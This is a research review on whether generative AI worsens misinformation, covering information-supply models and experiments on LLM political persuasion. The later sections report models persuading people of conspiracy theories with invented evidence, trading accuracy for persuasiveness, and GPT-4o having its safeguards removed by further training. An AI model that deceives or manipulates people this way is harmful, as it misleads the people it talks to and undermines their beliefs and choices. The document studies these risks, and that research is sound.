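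In the model, the stock of information can shrink gradually and then collapse. New reporting builds on what people already know, so it becomes very costly when the stock is low. With the numbers used in the paper's charts, the stock settles about a fifth lower if the share of search time that AI and platforms take from producers rises from 20 to 40 percent, and it falls to nothing at about 50 percent. These numbers are illustrative, so 50 percent is not a forecast. But if the model is right, a small decline so far does not rule out a collapse later.

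More accurate AI could make this worse. Chatbots' mistakes give readers a reason to visit the original source, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect readers to visit less as the mistakes become rarer.

The model then adds lies, which cost less to produce than truths. Some consumers can spot lies and ignore them, while the rest divide their time among producers according to how much each one publishes. If both groups value information equally, nobody produces lies as long as the share of consumers who can spot them, plus the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of a truth, is greater than 1. If 80 percent of consumers can spot lies, lying becomes profitable once a lie costs less than 20 percent as much as a truth. If the cost falls to 10 percent, lies make up about 80 percent of new information, again assuming that interest tails off at the rate used in the charts.

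A defender of the demand-side view would reject two of the assumptions behind this result. The model assumes that consumers read lies because they can't recognise them, but most heavy consumers of misinformation seem to seek it out. It also assumes that attention follows volume, which it generally doesn't. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that flooding has little effect because most people rely on a few sources they trust. If so, a thousand new websites would take almost no time away from the BBC. I find this objection persuasive against the part of the model about lies, but not against the part about lost income, which requires only that readers stop visiting.

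Several things could reverse the decline. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet favour making AI companies pay for the reporting they use, which would restore some of the lost income. They also favour holding producers and platforms accountable for falsehoods, which would discourage lying. AI could also help readers spot lies, although Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suspect that it currently helps liars more.

Krasowski (2026) is more optimistic in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*. In his model, people choose between websites and a chatbot that combines what the websites contain. A creator publishes only if the expected traffic covers the cost. AI takes some of the traffic but also makes publishing cheaper. His formula implies that the number of sources rises only if AI cuts creators' costs by a larger fraction than the share of users it takes. For example, if a chatbot takes half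 the users and cuts costs by 30 percent, the number of sources falls by 29 percent.

Krasowski's main result is that improving AI lowers the average quality of what people consume until AI is good enough at combining sources, after which further improvement raises quality, eventually above its level without AI. Quality falls at first because websites lose traffic and the lower costs mainly attract low-quality creators. Sandrini and Somogyi, in *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption*, find a similar pattern in a model of news and clickbait. Early improvements in AI help deceptive outlets and harm consumers, while later ones help consumers but still don't help news outlets.

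The two models give different results for very capable AI mainly because information goes out of date in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model but not in Krasowski's. In Krasowski's model, quality can keep rising while the number of sources shrinks towards zero. That is conceivable for questions about grammar or old software but makes little sense for news, since a chatbot can't work out what happened at last night's council meeting if nobody reported it. Krasowski also measures general quality rather than truth, and hasn't yet fitted the model to data.

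The studies he reviews suggest that the loss of traffic is real but uneven. Views and edits on Wikipedia fell after ChatGPT's release. Activity also fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, though one study found that answers there increased. Traffic to news publishers fell moderately, with no sign yet that LLMs were replacing editorial staff.

### Whether fakes make trusted news more valuable

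Reliable outlets might recover some of this income if fakes made readers value reliable news more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 percent of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The control group saw similar real pictures and had to say where they were taken. People got 28 percent of the answers right on the AI quiz, compared with 88 percent on the control quiz.

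People who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person). Their trust in the news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 version of the results and 0.1 in the 2025 version.

Yet they read more of the newspaper. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose browsing the researchers could track, daily visits rose by 2.5 percent relative to the control group over the next three days. After five months, the share who were still subscribers was about 1.1 percentage points higher. Few people cancel within five months, so this meant about a third fewer cancellations, which the researchers value at €456,000 a year for the newspaper.

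Campante and colleagues explain that a source can become more valuable even as people trust it less, as long as they trust the alternatives even less. This supports the suggestion in *Don't Panic Yet* that a flood of AI content may increase demand for authentic content. It also points to a gap in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, in which a producer's reputation doesn't affect its future profits.

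The benefit went to a respected newspaper, and most of the readers in the experiment already paid for it. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, while light readers' visits hardly changed. The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay for news, and the increase in visits was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. The experiment also tested only a reminder that fakes exist, so it doesn't measure the effect of living among them for years. It shows that fakes need not destroy demand for good journalism, but it leaves open whether the extra demand would make up for readers lost to chatbots.

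### Where supply really is short

The saturation argument assumes that supply is already large, which isn't true for some subjects. Data voids are the clearest case. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts that AI content could have a stronger effect in them, but questions why it would do better than authentic content or ordinary falsehoods. The comparison with authentic content is weak, because data voids lack it. The comparison with ordinary falsehoods is stronger, because one person can fill a void with a rumour typed on a phone. AI therefore matters only if its speed, volume or apparent detail gives it an advantage over such a rumour.

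Breaking news creates voids that last for hours. After a shooting, for example, people search for the attacker's name before the police release it. The evidence that these voids matter is indirect. The search experiments by Aslett and colleagues suggest that whatever fills a void can affect beliefs, but they did not compare AI-written material with anything else.

Voids about local matters can last for years. A town may have thousands of residents who want to know about a planning dispute and no reporter to cover it. The case for unmet demand here rests mostly on the theoretical argument in *Why Slop Matters* that some audiences are too small to repay the cost of writing for them. The same reasoning applies to accurate local news, but someone still has to attend planning meetings to produce it, while a made-up account needs no reporting. Lost traffic could widen the gap in coverage, since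 an outlet with few readers has little income to spare. The evidence still lacks a comparison of what residents read before and after AI-written local sites appear.

Some direct evidence exists for smaller languages, though it concerns what chatbots say more than what people read. The audit of 38 countries found that state control of the press affected GPT-5.5's answers in the local language, which suggests that a shortage of independent writing can matter even to people who never visit a propaganda site. Platforms also check less content in these languages. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that consumption of misinformation may not be low in the global south, so the 20-to-100 ratio may not hold there.

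Producers can also lack the means to make enough content, as with the low-capacity actors for whom Nyhan and colleagues make an exception. *Don't Panic Yet* concedes that cheaper production probably helps people who make misinformation proportionally more than it helps newsrooms, which have more money and a reputation to lose. The best evidence on how much it helps comes from documented propaganda campaigns. In the saturation model, a newcomer can gain from cheaper production without increasing total consumption. A reader who wants ten articles attacking the government will read ten either way, but an agency that could never afford writers may now supply three of them and choose whom to blame in them.

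## How far can AI move someone who is already in the conversation?

Early experiments on AI persuasion mostly used single messages, and they suggested that AI was no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference between LLMs and human persuaders. Seven of its twelve comparisons used one-off messages, some of them written by GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In an earlier study of single political messages, cited in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, making models bigger also seemed to help less and less. These results fitted the demand-side premise that persuasion is hard even when a message reaches someone.

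### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) tested conversations on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments covering 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

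The researchers varied almost everything about the persuader, including its post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text. In one version, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. In another, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

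| Change to the persuader | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 (GPT-4o), +3.6 (GPT-4.5) | – |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | +1.6 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
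| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025), −10 to −14 (GPT-4.5) |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | – |

The single messages moved opinion by six to seven points. Making a model larger mattered less than post-training. The researchers estimate that a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones would gain about 3 points on a base of 10.6. OpenAI added slightly more than that to GPT-4o in seven months, apparently without making it larger. The reward model also raised the effect of a small open model that runs on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. This matched the older GPT-4o, so an actor with little money could have a strong persuader that no AI company controls.

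Personalisation did much less than people had feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to sway voters with psychological profiles. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine other facts such as age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added more than a point. Personalisation helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so this result suggests an argument that works on one person works about as well on most others.

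The accuracy results are more worrying. An LLM with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, presumably because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

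The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move average opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the experiments.

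The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason the claims persuade. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

People may change their minds more easily about a policy proposal than about a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested AI persuasion about candidates in the 2024 American presidential race and in Canada's federal and Poland's presidential elections of 2025. It randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to its abstract, the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically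 do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even in the last stretch of the race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign, because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. A warning may put people on their guard, but they also learn from it that they are expected to listen to the argument.

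The comparison with advertisements was indirect, because it relied on earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a video advertisement and chatbots in the same experiment. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants.

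These figures count people who switched to agreeing, so they aren't comparable with movements on a 0-to-100 scale. The conversations also took much more of each person's time than an advertisement does. In the median conversation, a participant read 614 words from the chatbot over seven exchanges. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more people than one advertisement, but it doesn't show that a conversation persuades more people than several advertisements shown over the same ten minutes.

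A second experiment, in November 2025, had newer models argue against each participant's view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but the order was nearly the same in both experiments, with Claude first and Grok generally last. All the models did better when they argued for the liberal side. This could be a property of the models, or the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be easier to persuade than the liberals who do.

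### AI against expert persuaders

A skilled person in conversation is tougher competition for AI than a short advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against progressively better human persuaders in typed conversations. Three of their four experiments covered ten UK policy issues, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

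Some of the human persuaders were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. To find talented ones, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues. Everyone except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

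| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | – | About 10 |
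| AI without limits | – | 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool let debaters question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by only about a point, which could have been chance. No individual did reliably better than the AI, and the best debater's estimated effect was 4 points lower than the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

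Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so it was not arguing better than they were sentence for sentence.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI text, so nobody could paste in prepared answers, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers also normally use their voices and facial expressions. The study therefore provides strong evidence about typed conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence about doorstep canvassing.

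The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something and got larger gifts from those who gave. A pound that someone received a few minutes earlier is easy to give away, so the result is weak evidence about large or monthly donations, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to answers on a scale.

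### Is it the facts?

Hackenburg's team and *Levers* both explain these results mainly by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of persuaders. That figure describes group averages, so it doesn't show that claim density predicts how much any one person changes their mind.

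The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also had little idea which persuaders were unreliable. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

Other evidence doesn't fit as well. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. People can apparently use a few claims to persuade in a way that the AI did not. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the wait between them, so that test can't isolate the effect of the claims.

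In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments, which was to rely on facts, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They then had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Citing evidence and numbers had no clear relationship with opinion change, while urging the person to take some action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest. But a chatbot may be more likely to urge action once the person has started to agree, so the urging could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

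Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, both familiar in American politics, whereas the *Levers* experiments covered hundreds. People may already have heard most of the facts about the minimum wage, which might explain part of the disagreement. But familiarity can't explain why the same instruction helped one company's model and hurt another's. The safest reading is that making many claims is one effective way for an LLM to persuade, and that some models have other effective ways.

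It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, much of the effect doesn't depend on people weighing the facts.

### What is left after ten months

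In the *Levers* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their opinion experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 people answered the same questions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

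The AI's effect had therefore shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The remaining 1.9 points are an average, so they don't show how many people stayed convinced. A few people may have changed their minds for good while everyone else went back to their old view, or many people may have kept a small part of the shift. The estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

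The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it lost 60 percent of its size every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The two studies used different models and participants, so this comparison is rough, but earlier research on news articles found a similar pattern. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which about half the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted for up to a month.

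This makes timing very important in an election campaign. A conversation in the final week could still have much of its effect on polling day, while one the previous winter would have little. Fading matters less if the persuader wants something immediate, such as a donation. In the charity experiment, Save the Children kept the money from the first donation, even though neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

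The follow-up also helps address a common suspicion about such experiments, that participants only say what they think researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were real opinion change, but we can't tell from it how much of the 11 points that disappeared was real and how much was politeness.

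### Whether repeated conversations add up

Someone who uses a chatbot every day could have hundreds of conversations in those ten months, so it matters a great deal whether the effects accumulate. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each worth 13 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect remains a month later. If the effects add together, the person's opinion would eventually be about 22 points from where it started just after each conversation, falling to about 9 points just before the next. If each conversation only restores what has faded, the person's opinion would never move more than 13 points. The first case seems more likely when the chatbot has new arguments every time, and the second when it repeats itself.

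We can learn little from experiments on partisan media about whether repeated exposure persuades people more than a single exposure. In 2017, Baum and colleagues had Americans read articles in one or both of two weekly surveys. Each was either a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. They found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one. But no combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the results were compatible with two Fox articles having almost six times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction. They calculated that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of people.

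That conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer participants, and an AI conversation has a much larger effect than a short news article. Researchers could probably test whether a second conversation adds to the effect of the first with samples of the size they already recruit.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to the same LLM once a week for four weeks in spring 2025 about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Those who trusted LLMs more reported larger changes in their opinions.

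The title claims more than the design can support. Every participant talked to an AI, so Carrillo and colleagues can't say how convictions would have changed without one. The website also gave participants ready-made challenges to send, such as asking whether the AI was sure of what it had written, which probably made them harder to persuade. People who trust AI may also just be more willing to say that it influenced them.

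Kalla's eight-week experiment had a control group, and its secretly slanted assistant barely changed people's views. This suggests that small, incidental exposures don't add up to a large effect. So far, nobody seems to have tested what eight weeks of openly persuasive conversations would do.

### What the experiments leave out

The most obvious difference from ordinary life is that researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could leave early and mostly didn't, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. But they had already set aside time for a survey, and leaving meant moving on to another paid task rather than going to see friends. Participants in the contest with experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say this would be hard to reproduce without paying people, and that people who would never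 sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

The choice of issues probably makes the effects look larger too. *Levers* chose its first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left opinions room to move. Many participants had presumably never thought much about some of the 707 issues, and a person with no settled view of a housing regulation can move 15 points without abandoning an existing belief. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The *Nature* study partly addresses this concern, since nearly all Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump in the autumn of 2024.

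The persuaders were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that their AI might not be more persuasive than someone the person already trusts. Supply-side researchers worry that a chatbot could also become more persuasive after someone has used it for a year. None of these experiments tests that directly.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, make a more fundamental criticism. They write about chatbots that try to correct false beliefs, but the experiments they criticise have the same design as the ones discussed here. In their view, comparing opinions just before and just after a conversation treats persuasion as a dose, when it is a process that depends on who people think they are talking to. They add that an experiment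 should control the treatment, but in these experiments each participant has a different, unscripted conversation.

Wardle and colleagues cite transcripts from a study in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that such encounters may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and that this would not show up in an average.

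The criticism doesn't undermine the main result. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the average effect of talking to a given model with given instructions, however much the conversations vary. That average includes anyone who reacted against the chatbot, so if some people did, those who were persuaded must have moved further than the average. Wardle and colleagues accept that such experiments can detect persuasion. Their objection is stronger against claims about why persuasion happens, and the conflicting results on facts and evidence lend it some support.

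The ten-month follow-up addresses their complaint about short-term measurement. The close reading of transcripts they call for will be harder to do. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example conversations, because the rest often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

Two technical objections are less serious. The participants in the *Levers* experiments weren't representative of the UK, but weighting the results by age, sex and education made almost no difference. Although nearly all this research comes from rich countries, the study of voters found effects in Poland as well as in North America.

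### What becomes of "persuasion is hard"

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely hard. He is clearly right about the first hour after a conversation. The fifth premise of the demand-side argument, that persuasion is hard even when a message reaches someone, does not hold for an LLM that has someone's attention for ten minutes. Simon, Altay and Mercier could reasonably hold that premise in 2023, when nearly all the evidence came from advertisements and single messages.

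A weaker version of the demand-side argument survives, which is that lasting persuasion is hard. That still looks true, since even the best persuader anyone has tested had lost about 85 percent of its effect when the researchers checked again. But this version applies less to anything that happens soon after the conversation, such as a vote, a payment or a signature on a petition.

The *Levers* experiments don't test the premises about exposure. They paid people to have the conversation, so they couldn't test how hard it is to get someone into it. *Levers* itself calls people's willingness to sit through long political discussions a critical bottleneck.

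## Does AI persuade as well for falsehoods as for truths?

An AI that can move opinion by ten points would be less worrying if it could do so only in favor of true claims. The demand-side view gives some reason to expect this. *Misinformation reloaded?* suggests that panics about new media may rest on "the mistaken assumption that people are gullible". If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, an AI should persuade better when it argues for the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence. AI persuasion would then help accurate beliefs more than false ones, even if propagandists used it as much as everyone else.

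But falsehoods have an advantage too, because a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can rarely check it during a conversation.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared AI persuasion for and against conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the moon landing was faked, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. They then talked, typically for five to ten minutes, to an LLM randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, the researchers told the LLM that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent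 of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2 percent true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which further training had removed almost all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference because the standard model argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to.

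These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, because there was no control group that talked about something else. The lack of a control group probably matters little, since earlier studies with the same design found almost no change in such groups.

Truth may have an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The AI talked some people out of their theory almost completely, while its arguments for a theory made a larger number of people slightly more inclined to believe it.

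Participants didn't seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings were higher for debunking, so the finding about ratings is less secure than the one about belief.

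### When the truth does have an advantage

Undecided people may be the least able to resist a false argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, logic and probability with definite answers. Participants answered the questions, then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually an LLM, that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

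The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the LLM disagreed with the participant. When participants were 50 percent confident in their answer, the LLM succeeded about equally often whether it argued for a true or a false answer. When they were 90 percent confident, it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for a true one. Nearly all of this gap arose because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. As confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the LLM's estimated success rate fell from 82 to 60 percent among people who were right, but only from 83 to 77 percent among people who were wrong.

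This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which everyone started near the middle of the scale and truth was no more persuasive than falsehood on average. It also narrows the claim that people aren't gullible. People resist falsehoods about things they already know, but that doesn't mean they can recognise a bad argument about something unfamiliar.

People had more reason to be careful in a study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which paid participants for correct quiz answers. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Those who talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.4 percent right on questions where it argued for the correct answer, and 55.1 percent on questions where it argued for the wrong one. Arguing for the wrong answer changed scores more, by 15.1 points compared with 12.2, but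 it also had more room to do so, because most people would have been right without help. Claude corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, and reversed about 22 percent of those that would have been right. By that measure, it was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, even though participants were paid to be right.

The two studies had different results on whether people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline for its correct advice. Jones and colleagues had some participants talk to an LLM that was wrong in four conversations in a row. In the fifth, it still talked 48 percent of them out of a correct answer they had been confident about. An LLM with a perfect record did so with 38 percent, a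 difference that could be due to chance. The LLM's record mattered only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. The unreliable LLM then succeeded 21 percent of the time and the reliable one 67 percent. Jones and colleagues' participants earned nothing for being right, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. In politics, though, nobody reveals the correct answer after each conversation, and people rarely lose money for holding a wrong opinion.

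Better models may also reduce whatever advantage the truth has. Some falsehoods are hard to defend without contradicting oneself, and LLMs in these experiments abandoned a false position in 8 percent of conversations but a true one in only 1 of 1,467. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped some of the falsehoods that were hardest to defend. Human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. GPT-5's smaller gap, 15 points rather than 32, could be chance, but one would expect it if a strong enough persuader can make a good case for almost anything.

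### Telling the model to use only true claims

In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The instruction cut the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23 to 6 percent. Its debunking remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11 points. But its arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first two experiments.

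Part of this reduction came from the model not trying to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by roughly 8 points, which is 64 percent of its effect without the instruction. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the reduction, so the paper's own figures seem to contradict its claim that the instruction worked largely through non-compliance. The groups being compared were recruited separately rather than assigned at random, but the debunking effect was stable across them, so the third group is unlikely to have been harder to persuade.

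An increase of 8 points from almost entirely accurate claims is still large. Someone who wants to suggest that the moon landing was faked can truthfully say that NASA erased its original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast, that the American government was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, and that the flag appears to wave in the footage. They need only leave out that copies of the broadcast survive, that a rod held the flag out, and that the Soviet Union had a strong motive to expose a fake. Psychologists call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such an argument will find little to correct. Paltering is also how the accurate headline about a doctor who died after his vaccination could do more harm on Facebook than all the flagged falsehoods together.

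In a revision of July 2026, the researchers added a fourth experiment with four newer models. They again allowed the models to invent evidence, so only the developers' own safeguards could hold them back:

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
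| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

The three models that complied moved belief further than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation. Claude was at least as persuasive as the other two, though the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs. This fits the earlier finding that an AI's persuasiveness doesn't come from making things up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and so lowered belief in it.

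GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, at least when asked directly. But this protects only the people who use that model. A propagandist can choose another model, or remove a model's safeguards with further training, as the researchers did with GPT-4o for the first experiment. An instruction to be truthful is even easier to avoid, because whoever runs the chatbot can leave it out. These measures seem most useful when the company running a popular assistant wants it to be accurate.

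### Undoing the damage, and passing it on

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction. The researchers told them that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before either conversation. The correction also reversed the effect in the other experiments.

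So a belief that an AI has just created is not hard to remove. But the correction came within minutes, included an admission of deception, and answered the particular claims the person had heard. Someone misled by a propagandist's chatbot would get none of this automatically, and the demand-side argument suggests that few would look for it. The people in the study were influenced most by the last argument they heard, and the size of the swing suggests that they had no firm opinion to defend.

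The fourth experiment also asked participants to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion by the three models that complied, the share who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people who have started to believe something doubtful still worry that sharing it would hurt their reputation.

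Real posts might differ from imaginary ones, but if the people an AI misleads mostly keep their new belief to themselves, the AI has to reach each additional person itself, and the cost of exposure stays high. Those who were misled could still act on the belief in private, for instance when they vote or decide whether to vaccinate a child.

### Committed believers

People who already believe a conspiracy theory are a harder test for AI persuasion. *Misinformation reloaded?* says the problem is that consumers of misinformation "reject high-quality information and favor misinformation", rather than that they lack access to good information. If so, better arguments should do little to change their minds.

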